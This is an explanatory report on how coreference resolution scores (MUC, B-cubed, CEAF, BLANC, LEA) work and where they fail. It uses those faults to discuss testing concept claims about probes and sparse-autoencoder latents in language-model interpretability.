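# What the Known Faults of Coreference Scores Teach About Testing Concept Claims in Interpretability

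## What do coreference scores and concept claims have in common?

Coreference resolution is the task of working out which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. Researchers in natural language processing have used it since the 1960s to test how well programs understand text, and since the mid-1990s they have compared their programs in shared competitions with agreed scores. Those scores have faults, some of them serious, which researchers have spent about three decades finding and arguing over.

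Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside neural networks, and they often report that some internal part of a language model represents a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or deception. A safety team that wants to use such a part as an alarm needs the report to be true. The evidence usually includes a score. Like a coreference score, it often measures how well two groupings of the same items agree.

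### Grouping the mentions in a text

A mention is a stretch of text that refers to something. The two sentences "The president called her doctor. She asked him to reopen the clinic" contain six mentions: "the president", "her", "her doctor", "she", "him" and "the clinic". One mention can sit inside another, as "her" does in "her doctor". Not every pronoun is a mention. *Anaphora and Coreference Resolution* (Sukthanker, Poria and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "It was raining heavily", where "it" refers to nothing. A program has to recognise such cases before it can group mentions.

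Human annotators group the mentions in a text by what they refer to. Coreference papers call this reference grouping the "key". Here the key has three groups: "the president", "her" and "she"; "her doctor" and "him"; and "the clinic", which is a singleton because it is alone in its group. A program then produces its own grouping for the same text, and the score measures how far the two groupings agree.

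Programs make two basic kinds of error. A split divides one true group among several output groups, and a merge puts several true groups into one. A simple way to score both is to count pairs of mentions that share a group. The reference grouping has four such pairs, three among the mentions of the president and one between the mentions of the doctor. Precision (P) is the share of the program's pairs that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the four right pairs that the program found. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low.

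| Output | Pairs in the output | Right pairs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She" left on its own (a split) | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| President and doctor in one group (a merge) | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| "She" moved to the doctor's group (both errors) | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Splitting one entity's mentions lowers recall, and merging mentions of different entities lowers precision. "The clinic" pairs with no other mention, so a program that correctly leaves it unlinked gets no credit.

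The main coreference scores count different things. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, gives the usual intuition that MUC works on links between mentions, B-cubed on single mentions, and CEAF on whole entities. The field has three scores because coreference is hard to measure. Judging one link is an ordinary yes-or-no classification, as *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) points out, but the full task has no such obvious measure. It is also harder to score than ordinary clustering, because a program can miss some mentions and invent others, in which case its groups and the correct ones do not contain the same items.

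Porada also notes that none of these scores depends on what the mentions mean or where they appear in the text. They depend only on which items are grouped together. This is useful here because the same arithmetic can be applied to groups of anything.

### Activations, probes and latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand numbers long, called the activation. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is a fixed set of weights for adding up the numbers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers look for concepts in directions more than in single neurons because one neuron often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

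A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. Researchers label texts for the property they care about and fit the probe to those labels. If the probe does well on new texts, the activations carry information about the property. Barez and colleagues insist that a good result shows no more than this. The probe may be responding to a nuisance attribute, a different property that tends to occur with the target. Their example is word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. Even if the information is there, the model's later layers may never use it.

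A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In symbols, h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists how much of each to use. In its standard form, training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

on average over a large body of text. The squared error penalises a poor reconstruction. The term with λ penalises the total size of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of z is a latent. It fires on the inputs where its entry is above zero and is silent on the rest.

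That formula doesn't refer to any concept, so the latents have to be named afterwards. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* describes the common procedure, in which each latent gets a one-sentence explanation and a language model then tries to predict from that sentence where the latent will fire in new text.

A concept claim is a claim that a particular probe, direction, latent or set of latents represents a named concept. There is some dispute about how much "represents" requires. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) adopts the working hypothesis that the latent must fire reliably when the concept occurs in the input, and that changing the latent must change the corresponding concept in the output. Barez and colleagues' definition of a "feature" likewise requires it to be both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. Agreement between groupings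 bears only on the first requirement, so coreference can't teach us how to test the causal one.

### How the two line up

The definitions of precision and recall carry over exactly for one latent and one concept. Suppose a researcher has named a latent "deception", and annotators mark the 40 tokens in a fixed collection that belong to deceptive passages. The latent fires on 30 tokens, 24 of which the annotators marked. Its precision is 24/30, or 0.8, its recall is 24/40, or 0.6, and its F1 is about 0.69.

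Researchers already score latents this way. *SAE-Audit* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to check a language model's predictions about clinical trials, and it compares the latents with annotations by clinical experts. The latents detected 58 attributes with an F1 above 0.5, while a random dictionary detected 19 and the model's own neurons detected 5. The 19 is a chance baseline, the score that a random or untrained system earns under the same procedure, and without it the 58 would look more impressive than it should.

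With many latents and many concepts the parallel loosens.

| In coreference | In interpretability | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | Token, or a whole input | Exact for scoring: both are items to sort |
| True group | The inputs where the concept is present | Partial: one input can belong to many such sets |
| Output group | The inputs where a latent fires, or a probe answers yes | Partial: someone has to choose a cut-off |
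| Split | Several latents share one concept | Partial: the finer division may be legitimate |
| Merge | One latent fires for several concepts | Partial: the "several" may be one broader concept |
| Singleton | A concept with a single example in the data | Suggestive only |

Testing concept claims is easier than scoring coreference in one respect, because the tokens are given in advance and there are no mentions to miss or invent. It is harder in another, because concepts have no single correct level of detail. Splitting a coreference cluster is always an error, since all the mentions of the president refer to one person and belong together. But Barez and colleagues describe a latent for "bank" that is replaced, in a larger autoencoder, by separate latents for investment banks and river banks, and most people would call that split an improvement.

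Researchers also need a matching rule, such as one-to-one or many-to-one, to decide which latents to compare with which concept. They often base this choice on untested assumptions. *Position* (2026), a paper about unstated assumptions in interpretability, lists four behind claims based on sparse autoencoders: that the autoencoder recovers the model's true features, that these features do not divide into simpler ones, that each corresponds to a single coherent concept, and that the set includes every feature that matters causally. The middle two mean, roughly, that there are no splits and no merges, which coreference researchers would measure rather than assume.

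This report makes its own comparison between the two fields; a search for an earlier version found only related work. *A Unified View of Evaluation Metrics for Structured Prediction* (2023) brings MUC, B-cubed and CEAF into one framework based on matching, for evaluating the outputs of language-processing systems. *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation* (2026) deals with the same two errors, splitting and "lumping", in bibliographic databases, where the task is to tell which papers come from the same person. It reports the two errors separately, on the ground that pairwise scores and B-cubed only summarise the quality of the clustering as a whole. The closest work in interpretability is *Case Study*, an unsigned web page that judges SAE latents by standards from measurement theory, neuroscience, pharmacology and the philosophy of science. It rates the evidence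 for them as weak by every standard and does not use coreference.

### Where the correspondence breaks

A reference grouping normally puts each mention in exactly one group, though there are exceptions. In an example from Sukthanker and colleagues, "Kathrine and Maggie love reading" is followed by "they", which refers to both women together. Most of the prominent algorithms up to 2018 did not handle such cases. With concepts, overlap is normal. A French sentence about a dishonest lawyer is an instance of French, of law and of dishonesty, and several latents will normally fire on it at once. A score that relies on every item having one group therefore needs changes before anyone can apply it to latents.

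Concepts can also overlap inside the network, meaning that their directions are not at right angles. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case. Two unrelated features, each present with the same small probability, share a single number, which is 1 when only the first is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither or both are. A linear readout of that number can explain at most half of the variance of either feature, however rare they are. A readout that sets negative values to zero recovers the first feature except when both are present, and one that flips the sign first does the same for the second. A researcher who tried only a linear probe might wrongly conclude from the low score that the features were missing.

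Activations also come in degrees, whereas a mention is either in a group or not. A latent may have an activation of 0.3 on one token and 12 on another, so someone has to choose the threshold at which it counts as firing. *Case Study* criticizes researchers for typically choosing this threshold after the fact and not reporting it. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall, so an F1 score describes a latent at a particular threshold. Some newer autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent during training, which determines when the latent fires. But the training objective is still about reconstruction, so the learned threshold may not match the boundary of any human concept.

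Both fields use labels whose definitions are contested, and the difference between "deception" and coreference in this respect is one of degree. Porada's thesis examines seven coreference datasets and finds that they differ in what they count as coreference. An older dataset, ACE, covered only people, organisations, geopolitical entities, facilities and locations, while OntoNotes, long the standard one, covers nearly any noun phrase and some verbs. Other researchers have proposed relations of "near-identity" for cases where a plain yes or no does not fit.

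A larger difference is where the labels come from. Coreference annotators label the text independently of the program's output. A latent is usually named from the inputs on which it fires most strongly, so confirming the name on those same inputs is circular. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, treat a latent's description as a hypothesis. They rate it as weakly supported if the evidence is a selection of inputs that activate the latent, and as moderately supported if it predicts firing on unseen positive and negative examples. *SAE-Audit* took a step toward such a test by having one language model write the names and another use them to pick out the passages where the latent fires. For predictions of whether a trial would be completed, 46% of the selected latents passed, compared with 25% of neurons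 and 20% of random directions. In a harder version of the test, the figures fell to 25%, 7% and 4%. A latent may fail such a test because it is incoherent or because its description is bad, an objection that *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* raises against the whole procedure.

The most important difference is that a coreference score measures only whether a program's groups are right, however it arrived at them, while a concept claim is about the inside of a model. The groups tested for a concept claim also come from a second network, an autoencoder, rather than from the model itself. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same kind of autoencoder twice on the same data, changing only the random seed, often fewer than half of the latents recur. A good or poor score may therefore reflect the autoencoder and reveal little about the model.

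Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. The lowest is that some decoder predicts the feature better with the activations than without them. The next four are accurate readout, recovery of the feature's actual direction, replacement of the activation without disturbing the model's behaviour, and causal use. The highest is an account of the mechanism that correctly predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to. A high F1 between firing and labels is evidence for the lowest two levels, but the higher levels seem hard to establish from agreement alone.

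*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows the gap in a controlled case. It takes a probe that reads truth from a model's activations during a true-or-false task and identifies the latents that align best with the probe. Editing latents that mattered only to the probe mainly changed the probe's reading, while editing latents that the probe shared with the model's output produced larger and more coherent changes in the model's behaviour. The result comes from one narrow task and may not generalise. It also applies only to latents chosen by geometry, and a selection that also considered their activity found many more that affected behaviour.

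Interventions can also give misleading results. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2024 case from Makelov and colleagues in which an edit along a direction that tracked a concept changed the model's answer. The direction combined a part that correlated with the concept but had no connection to the output with a part that could affect the output but was normally dormant. The edit carried the signal from the first part to the second, along a route the model had not been using.

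## How do the main coreference scores work?

Counting pairs, as in the example of the president and her doctor, gives large groups most of the weight. A group of n mentions contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a group of 20 has 190 pairs and a group of two has one. A program could score well on a story by getting the main character right, even if it got nearly everyone else wrong. Since 1995 researchers have proposed several other ways of counting. *Scoring Coreference Chains with Split-Antecedent Anaphors* (Paun, Yu and colleagues, 2023) lists MUC, B-cubed, CEAF, BLANC and LEA as the most widely used.

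A small example shows how the scores differ. *Scoring Coreference Partitions of Predicted Mentions* (Pradhan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) adapted it from the paper that introduced MUC. Each letter stands for a mention.

- Reference: {a, b, c} and {d, e, f, g}
- Output: {a, b}, {c, d} and {f, g, h, i}

The program missed e and added h and i, which are not in the reference. It also linked c to d, which refer to different things. The reference has nine pairs and the output has eight, but only ab and fg are in both, so plain pair counting gives an F1 of 0.24. The scores below range from 0.28 to 0.53 on the same output.

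In the formulas, K is a reference group, R is an output group, |K| is the number of mentions in K, and K ∩ R is the set of mentions that K and R share. The formulas give recall, and swapping the reference and the output gives precision.

### MUC and B-cubed

The MUC score is named after the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of competitions in extracting information from text. *A Model-Theoretic Coreference Scoring Scheme* (Vilain, Burger and colleagues, 1995) proposed it for the sixth conference, to replace a scorer that compared a program's links with the specific links annotators had recorded. Three links can join four mentions in 16 different ways, but annotators record only one of them, so a program could group the mentions correctly and still lose marks.

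Their solution was to count how many links are missing, whichever ones they are. A group of n mentions needs n − 1 links to hold it together. If the output breaks the group into p pieces, then p − 1 links are missing and n − p are present. Summing over all reference groups gives

recall = Σ(|K| − p(K)) / Σ(|K| − 1)

where p(K) is the number of pieces. A mention that the program missed counts as a piece of its own.

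In the example, the output splits {a, b, c} into {a, b} and {c}, so it keeps one of the two necessary links. It splits {d, e, f, g} into {d}, {e} and {f, g}, so it keeps one of three. Recall is therefore 2/5, or 0.40. For precision, the reference leaves {a, b} whole, splits {c, d} in two and splits {f, g, h, i} into three pieces. Two of the output's five links are correct, so precision and F1 are also 0.40.

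A singleton needs no links and adds zero to both sums, so MUC gives no credit for singletons that the program correctly leaves alone. Amit Bagga and Breck Baldwin proposed B-cubed in 1998 because of this problem and because MUC treats all wrong links alike. Baldwin, Morton and colleagues, in *Description of the UPENN CAMP System as Used for Coreference*, give an example with 12 mentions in groups of five, two and five. One output merges the group of two with a group of five, and another merges the two groups of five. Each merge takes one wrong link, so both outputs get a MUC precision of 9/10, even though the first merge creates 10 wrong pairs of mentions and the second creates 25.

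B-cubed scores every mention separately and then takes the average. A mention's recall is the share of its reference group that the program put in the same output group as that mention. Its precision is the share of its output group that belongs with it. Since all the mentions in K ∩ R get the same mark, the average can be written as

recall = Σ(|K ∩ R|² / |K|) / Σ|K|

where the upper sum runs over every combination of a reference group and an output group. Under this rule the precision of the two merges is 0.76 and 0.58. The marks for the worked example are as follows.

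| Mention | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 | 2/4 | 2/4 | – | – | 0.42 |
| Precision | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | 2/4 | 2/4 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

F1 is 5/11, or 0.45. Pradhan and colleagues report 0.46 because they round precision and recall first. Mentions c and d both earn some credit, even though neither shares an output group with any other mention it belongs with, because each counts as a correct member of its own group.

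Mentions are usually weighted equally, but the definition doesn't require it. Baldwin and colleagues recommend equal weights for information extraction, where every mention may matter. For a search engine that shows the user one set of documents per person, they would weight every group equally. With that weighting, the two merges have precisions of 0.80 and 0.75, so most of the difference between them disappears.

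Their own program also scored lower under B-cubed than under MUC on the same files, with precision falling from 81% to 78% and recall from 45% to 31%. They attribute the lower recall to the program's failure to join large groups. MUC penalizes a missing link between two large groups no more than one between two lone mentions.

### CEAF

Luo (2005), in *A Performance Metric for Coreference Resolution*, objected that B-cubed can use the same group more than once. In the worked example, B-cubed uses {c, d} twice, for c's share of {a, b, c} and for d's share of {d, e, f, g}. CEAF, short for "constrained entity-alignment F-measure", prevents this by pairing each reference group with at most one output group, and each output group with at most one reference group. It uses the allowed set of pairs with the highest total similarity.

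That requires a measure of how similar two groups are. Luo considered giving one point for identical groups and none otherwise, or one point for any overlap at all. Neither can tell {a, b} from {a} as an answer to {a, b, c}. The two measures that Luo kept give the two forms of CEAF:

- mention CEAF: φ(K, R) = |K ∩ R|
- entity CEAF: φ(K, R) = 2|K ∩ R| / (|K| + |R|)

Recall is the total similarity of the best pairing, divided by the total that a perfect output would earn:

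recall = Σφ(K, its partner) / Σφ(K, K)

The bottom sum is the number of mentions in the reference for mention CEAF, and the number of groups for entity CEAF.

In the example, the best pairing matches {a, b, c} with {a, b} and {d, e, f, g} with {f, g, h, i}, and leaves {c, d} unpaired. The two groups in each pair share two mentions. Mention CEAF therefore has a recall of 4/7 and a precision of 4/8, for an F1 of 0.53. For entity CEAF, the similarities are 4/5 and 4/8, which sum to 1.3. Dividing by the two reference groups gives a recall of 0.65, and dividing by the three output groups gives a precision of 0.43, for an F1 of 0.52.

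With 20 groups on each side, there are about 2.4 quintillion complete pairings, too many to check one by one. Luo's first version of CEAF, in an IBM report, repeatedly took the most similar pair still available, which doesn't always give the highest total similarity. Suppose reference group A shares five mentions with output group 1 and four with group 2, while B shares four with group 1 and none with group 2. Pairing A with 1 first leaves B with group 2, for a total of five shared mentions, while pairing A with 2 and B with 1 gives eight. CEAF now uses the Kuhn–Munkres algorithm, which always finds the highest total.

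Entity CEAF measures the similarity between two groups as the F1 of one against the other, as in the earlier example of the "deception" latent. A researcher who used it on many latents and concepts would have to justify the one-to-one rule, since a model might not store each concept in a single latent.

### BLANC and LEA

MUC gives no direct credit for keeping two mentions apart when they refer to different things. Recasens and Hovy (2010) considered none of the existing measures fully adequate, and in *BLANC* they adapted the Rand index, an older score for clusterings. The Rand index is the share of all pairs on which two groupings agree, either that the pair belongs together or that it doesn't.

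The plain Rand index works badly for coreference because most pairs of mentions are unrelated. Take 100 mentions that form 50 groups of two. They make 4,950 pairs, of which only 50 are links. A program that links nothing at all agrees with the reference on 4,900 pairs and gets 0.99. BLANC avoids this by calculating one F1 for links and another for non-links, and averaging them:

BLANC = (F_links + F_non-links) / 2

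The program that links nothing now scores 0 on links and 0.99 on non-links, which makes 0.50.

The original version assumed that the program had found exactly the right mentions. Luo, Pradhan and colleagues (2014), in *An Extension of BLANC to System Mentions*, removed that assumption by counting a pair as an error if one side lacks it altogether. With C for the set of linked pairs on each side, their formula is

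F_links = 2|C_K ∩ C_R| / (|C_K| + |C_R|)

and the one for non-links has the same form. If neither side has any links, only the non-links count, and if neither has any non-links, only the links count. BLANC for the worked example is 0.37.

Moosavi and Strube (2016), in *Which Coreference Evaluation Metric Do You Trust?*, returned to counting links only. They had found that B-cubed, CEAF and BLANC all give credit for merely detecting a mention, even when every link the program makes to it is wrong, as with c and d above. Their score, LEA ("link-based entity-aware"), takes the share of each group's pairs that the program got right and weights it by the size of the group:

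recall = Σ(|K| × correct pairs in K / all pairs in K) / Σ|K|

The output contains one of the three pairs in {a, b, c} and one of the six in {d, e, f, g}, so recall is (3 × 1/3 + 4 × 1/6) / 7, or 0.24. For precision, the only pair in {a, b} is correct, the only pair in {c, d} is wrong, and one of the six pairs in {f, g, h, i} is correct. Precision is therefore (2 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 4 × 1/6) / 8, or 0.33, and F1 is 0.28.

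A singleton has no pairs, so Moosavi and Strube treat it as linked to itself, and it earns credit only if the output contains the same singleton. By default, they measure a group's importance by its size, but a user who cared more about people than places could give people more weight.

### Why one output gets such different marks

The table compares the five scores explained above. The third column shows how much a reference group of 20 counts towards recall, relative to a group of two. The last column shows what happens to each score if the program leaves out the group {c, d}, whose only link is wrong.

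| Score | Unit | Weight of 20 against 2 | Pairings allowed | F1 | F1 without {c, d} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUC | Necessary link | 19 to 1 | Any | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| B-cubed | Mention | 10 to 1 | Any | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Mention CEAF | Mention | 10 to 1 | One-to-one | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Entity CEAF | Group | 1 to 1 | One-to-one | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| LEA | Pair within a group | 10 to 1 | Any | 0.28 | 0.31 |

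MUC and LEA both count links, but MUC divides by the number of links needed to hold a group together, while LEA divides by the number of pairs in the group. The link between f and g is one of the three needed to hold {d, e, f, g} together and one of the group's six pairs, so the program's score for that group is a third under MUC and a sixth under LEA. The gap widens with group size. If a program splits a group of 20 into two groups of 10, it loses one of the 19 necessary links, so its MUC recall is 0.95. It also loses 100 of the 190 pairs, so its LEA recall is 0.47.

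Group size matters least for entity CEAF, where missing a story's main character altogether lowers recall no more than missing someone who appears twice. Whether that is a fault depends on the application, as with the search engine Baldwin and colleagues had in mind.

The pairing rule explains most of the last column. Under CEAF, {c, d} has no partner and only lowers precision, so removing it raises the score. The effect is largest for entity CEAF, where {c, d} is one of only three output groups. B-cubed has no pairing rule and gives partial credit for c and d, so removing {c, d} lowers its score. MUC and LEA rise slightly because the output has one fewer wrong link.

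### The CoNLL average

A competition needs a single ranking. The Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL) held coreference competitions in 2011 and 2012 and ranked the programs by an average:

CoNLL score = (F1 of MUC + F1 of B-cubed + F1 of entity CEAF) / 3

The score is 0.46 for the worked example. It is still commonly used. For instance, *Transformer-based coreference resolution modeling for Amharic text* reports it alongside MUC, B-cubed, BLANC and both forms of CEAF.

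The three scores often rank the same programs differently. Holen (2013), in *Critical Reflections on Evaluation Practices in Coreference Resolution*, compared their rankings of the competing programs using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Between MUC and entity CEAF, τ was 0.22 in 2011 and 0.46 in 2012. Ignoring ties, this means the two scores put a pair of programs in the same order about 61% of the time in 2011 and 73% in 2012. Luo and colleagues report much higher correlations for the same competitions, from 0.92 to 0.97 between their version of BLANC and the other scores. But they correlated F1 values rather than ranks, and a few very weak programs, which do badly on any score, can raise such a correlation, so Holen's figures are probably the better guide when programs are close in quality.

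Moosavi and Strube argue that averaging unreliable scores doesn't produce a reliable one. Averaging also hides the balance between precision and recall, which matters to anyone who wants to use the program. One entry in the 2012 competition, "xu", came fifth under both MUC and LEA but eleventh under entity CEAF, and the average put it ninth.

Different implementations of the same score can give different numbers. The papers that introduced B-cubed and CEAF gave examples only for programs that had found exactly the right mentions, and other researchers extended the scores to other cases in different ways. For a reference of {a, b, c} and an output of {a, b, d}, Pradhan and colleagues report that one variant of B-cubed gives a precision of 1.00 and another gives 0.56, while the original definition gives 0.44. The scorer used in the two competitions also had a bug. When Pradhan and colleagues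 rescored the programs with a corrected version, the rankings stayed largely the same but the B-cubed scores dropped considerably. CoNLL's *Reference Implementation of Coreference Scoring Algorithms* is now the agreed version, and a committee of experts has verified it.

### Luo's two requirements

One of Luo's two requirements for a good score is that it tell better outputs from worse ones. MUC fails this on the two merges of 12 mentions because it gives both an F1 of 0.95. The other scores all rate the merge of the two large groups lower. B-cubed gives it 0.74 and the other merge 0.86, mention CEAF gives 0.58 and 0.83, and entity CEAF gives 0.67 and 0.73.

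This test depends on knowing beforehand which output is better, which isn't always clear. Moosavi and Strube compared three ways of splitting a single group: 20 mentions into 18 and 2, 20 into 16 and 4, and 10 into 5, 3 and 2. LEA and CEAF rank the three-way split last, B-cubed ranks it second, and BLANC ranks it first. Moosavi and Strube concede that people would also find these cases hard to rank. LEA, their own score, also fails to reflect some differences. If a program adds one wrong mention to a correct group of n, the group's share of correct pairs falls by 2/(n + 1). LEA weights that share by the new group's size, n + 1, so the weighted loss is always 2, whatever the group's original size.

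Luo's other requirement is that a score should be easy to interpret, so that someone who sees it can say roughly what percentage of the output is correct. (In these papers, "interpretability" refers to reading a score, not to neural networks.) Moosavi and Strube are stricter. They say a high score should mean that the program found the vast majority of the links and groups, and a program that found none should get zero.

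Luo reads mention CEAF as the percentage of mentions in the right groups, and entity CEAF as the percentage of groups that are right. The second reading is too generous, because entity CEAF gives credit for partial matches. In the worked example, entity CEAF is 0.52, although none of the three output groups matches a reference group exactly. CEAF and B-cubed also fail the stricter condition about zero. If the program had output only {c, d}, it would have no correct link, and MUC and LEA would both be 0, but B-cubed would be 0.14, mention CEAF 0.22 and entity CEAF 0.27.

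## Which wrong outputs do coreference scores reward?

In the worked example, an output containing only {c, d} earned points under B-cubed and both forms of CEAF, although c and d refer to different things. The same fault occurs on full-sized test sets, where it can change which program ranks higher. Researchers usually demonstrate it by deliberately damaging a program's output, or building an obviously useless one, and checking whether the score falls as it should. They give scores out of 100, so this section does too.

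Two useless outputs are good tests of a coreference score. One puts all the mentions in a text into a single group, and the other leaves every mention on its own. A program can produce either without understanding the text, so their scores serve as chance baselines. A real program's score means little unless it is well above both.

### Merging everything

Moosavi and Strube tried putting all mentions in a single group on the English test set of the 2012 CoNLL competition, using the mentions annotators marked. This output got a MUC score of 87.91, while one of the best programs of the time got 72.60.

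The arithmetic is simple. The test set has 19,764 mentions in 4,532 reference groups, spread over 348 sections of text. Holding the reference groups together takes 19,764 − 4,532 = 15,232 links. Putting each section into one group takes 19,764 − 348 = 19,416 links. The merged output breaks up no reference group, so its recall is 100, and its precision is 15,232/19,416, or about 78. For N mentions in E reference groups and T texts, the general rule is

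precision = (N − E) / (N − T)

The result depends mostly on how often a text mentions each entity. With two mentions per entity, precision is a little over 50, and with 50 mentions it is about 98.

Long texts therefore make the problem worse. *Three New Methods for Evaluating Reference Resolution* found that MUC gives counterintuitively high scores to simplistic methods on long texts with many repeated references. Novels are an extreme case. *How to Evaluate Coreference in Literary Texts?* (Duron-Tejedor, Amsili and Poibeau, 2024) counts 11,888 mentions of characters in the French novel *Manon Lescaut*, which form 143 groups and 56 singletons. By the formula above, a program that treated every mention as the same character would get a MUC score of about 99.

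B-cubed and LEA give a single large group a much lower score, because their precision for it is roughly the chance that two random mentions refer to the same entity. That chance is small in most texts, but nearly half of the mentions in *Manon Lescaut* refer to its narrator, so there the chance is about a quarter and both scores would still be about 40.

Comparing 87.91 with 72.60 is a little unfair to the real program, which had to find the mentions itself. When Moosavi and Strube merged mentions that a program had found, many of which weren't in the reference, MUC fell to 44.28, B-cubed was 4.91 and entity CEAF was 2.80. MUC therefore rewards wrong merges most when researchers give the program the correct mentions, as they often do to study linking by itself.

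Programs can also merge everything by accident. Many judge mentions two at a time and then put all connected mentions into one group, so a single wrong link is enough to join two large groups. Nath, Venkatesha and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Any Other Thoughts, Hedgehog?* on a related task, grouping the remarks in a discussion with the questions they led to. One baseline linked remarks with similar BERT representations, and another used the language model Llama 2 to judge each pair. In recordings of people weighing blocks, both baselines linked so many pairs that nearly all the remarks ended up in one group. Both scored 89.5 on MUC, 13.2 on B-cubed and 3.3 on entity CEAF. The best system in the study scored far higher on B-cubed and entity CEAF, but only 74.2 on MUC.

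### Half an entity against two halves

Entity CEAF penalizes merging heavily, but it can penalize splitting too much. Moosavi and Strube show this with a news passage that mentions the American administration eight times. Four mentions are singular (its name and three uses of "it") and four are plural ("they", "them" and so on). One output finds all eight but puts the singular and plural mentions in separate groups. Another finds only the four singular mentions.

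| Output | MUC | B-cubed | Mention CEAF | Entity CEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight mentions, in two groups | 92.30 | 66.66 | 50.00 | 44.44 |
| Four mentions, in one group | 60.00 | 40.00 | 66.66 | 66.66 |

The output with all eight mentions contains 12 of the 28 correct pairs, and the other contains six. Both forms of CEAF still rank the smaller output higher because of the one-to-one rule. A group of four has a similarity of 2 × 4/(4 + 8), or 2/3, to the reference group of eight. If it is the only group in the output, recall and precision are both 2/3. Adding the other four mentions as a second group leaves recall unchanged, because the reference group is already matched, and halves precision. LEA has no such rule, and its formula would give the larger output 60 and the smaller one 35.

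CEAF's ranking can make sense for some uses. If the output fills a database with one record per organisation, an incomplete record may do less harm than two records for the same government. But then a score of 44 doesn't mean that the program found less of the entity, even though most readers would take it that way.

Duron-Tejedor and colleagues report that BookNLP, a program for analysing fiction, sometimes made this kind of error on French novels, breaking long groups into several parts. Under entity CEAF, each extra part of a main character lowers precision as much as an invented character would. The penalty also doesn't depend on the size of the split group. In Moosavi and Strube's tests, splitting a group of 20 into two groups of ten lowered the score as much as splitting a group of four into two pairs.

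They also tested outputs with invented mentions. A program that links two invented mentions only to each other leaves the correct groups intact, whereas adding an invented mention to a correct group spoils that group. Entity CEAF was nevertheless lowest for the outputs with separate groups of invented mentions. Of the six scores, only LEA penalized an invented pair less than a single invented mention added to a correct group.

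### Credit for finding mentions

In their most worrying experiment, Moosavi and Strube started from the output of the same leading program. They took correct mentions that the program had missed and linked them in pairs that referred to different things, which added 1,350 incorrect groups. In a separate test, they improved the original output by removing 1,075 mentions whose links were all wrong.

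| Output | MUC | B-cubed | Entity CEAF | BLANC | CoNLL average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.60 | 60.52 | 57.05 | 61.31 | 63.39 |
| 1,350 wrong pairs added | 69.38 | 62.21 | 58.35 | 67.68 | 63.31 |
| 1,075 wrongly linked mentions removed | 75.24 | 60.67 | 53.27 | 59.25 | 63.06 |

Only MUC moved clearly in the right direction both times. B-cubed, entity CEAF and BLANC all rose when the output got worse, BLANC by more than six points. Entity CEAF and BLANC also fell when the output got better. The CoNLL average, which is calculated from other columns, barely fell when the output got worse and fell more when it got better.

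Moosavi and Strube call this the "mention identification effect". Suppose a program has missed two mentions, each from a different two-mention reference group, and now links them to each other.

- B-cubed gives each mention a recall of 1/2, where it had zero before, because each counts as a correct member of its own group.
- Entity CEAF can pair the new group with either reference group. They share one mention, so the similarity is 2 × 1/(2 + 2), or 1/2. A group without a single correct link gets half marks.
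- BLANC counts all the pairs that the program correctly keeps apart. A newly found mention forms a correct non-link with nearly every other mention in the text.

In the experiment, adding wrong groups lowered B-cubed precision from 66.07 to 63.98 and entity CEAF precision from 59.41 to 53.06. But recall rose by about five points under B-cubed and ten under entity CEAF, which more than offset the loss. So "recall" in these scores can't be read as the share of correct links or entities that the program found, because adding wrong groups shouldn't increase that share.

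A second version of the experiment is harder to interpret. Moosavi and Strube describe adding 283 wrong groups, each larger than a pair. B-cubed and BLANC rose again, and entity CEAF fell slightly, to 56.51. However, the reported MUC precision corresponds to 283 added links, while the reported CEAF figures correspond to about 2,430 added groups. Both figures can be right only if most of the added groups had a single member, which would contradict the description. The version that added 1,350 pairs is better evidence because its figures agree with its description.

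The effect probably changed some rankings in the 2012 competition. The official average ranked two entries, "chen" and "chunyuang", above "xu", but LEA ranked them below it. Those two had found more mentions than the winning program, but 1,850 and 1,735 of the mentions in their outputs had no correct link, compared with 757 for "xu". Moosavi and Strube say only that the different rankings "could be" a result of the effect. That caution seems right, since the programs also differed in other ways.

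A program that finds mentions has done part of the job, but when a score for grouping also gives credit for finding them, nobody can tell how much of the total came from finding mentions and how much from grouping them.

### Why singletons inflate a score

In the CoNLL test set the annotators didn't mark singletons, so the question of how to score them hardly arose. Many other datasets include them, often in large numbers. *A Rule Based Solution to Co-reference Resolution in Clinical Text* (2025) reports that 30 to 60% of the mentions in its medical datasets were singletons. Its authors point out that a program that produced no links at all would still get credit for every one of them, and that the official scoring script therefore gave much higher marks than a method of their own that ignored singletons. (Their own method had a different problem. It marked a link as wrong if it skipped over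 a mention in between, which brings back the dependence on particular links that MUC was designed to remove.)

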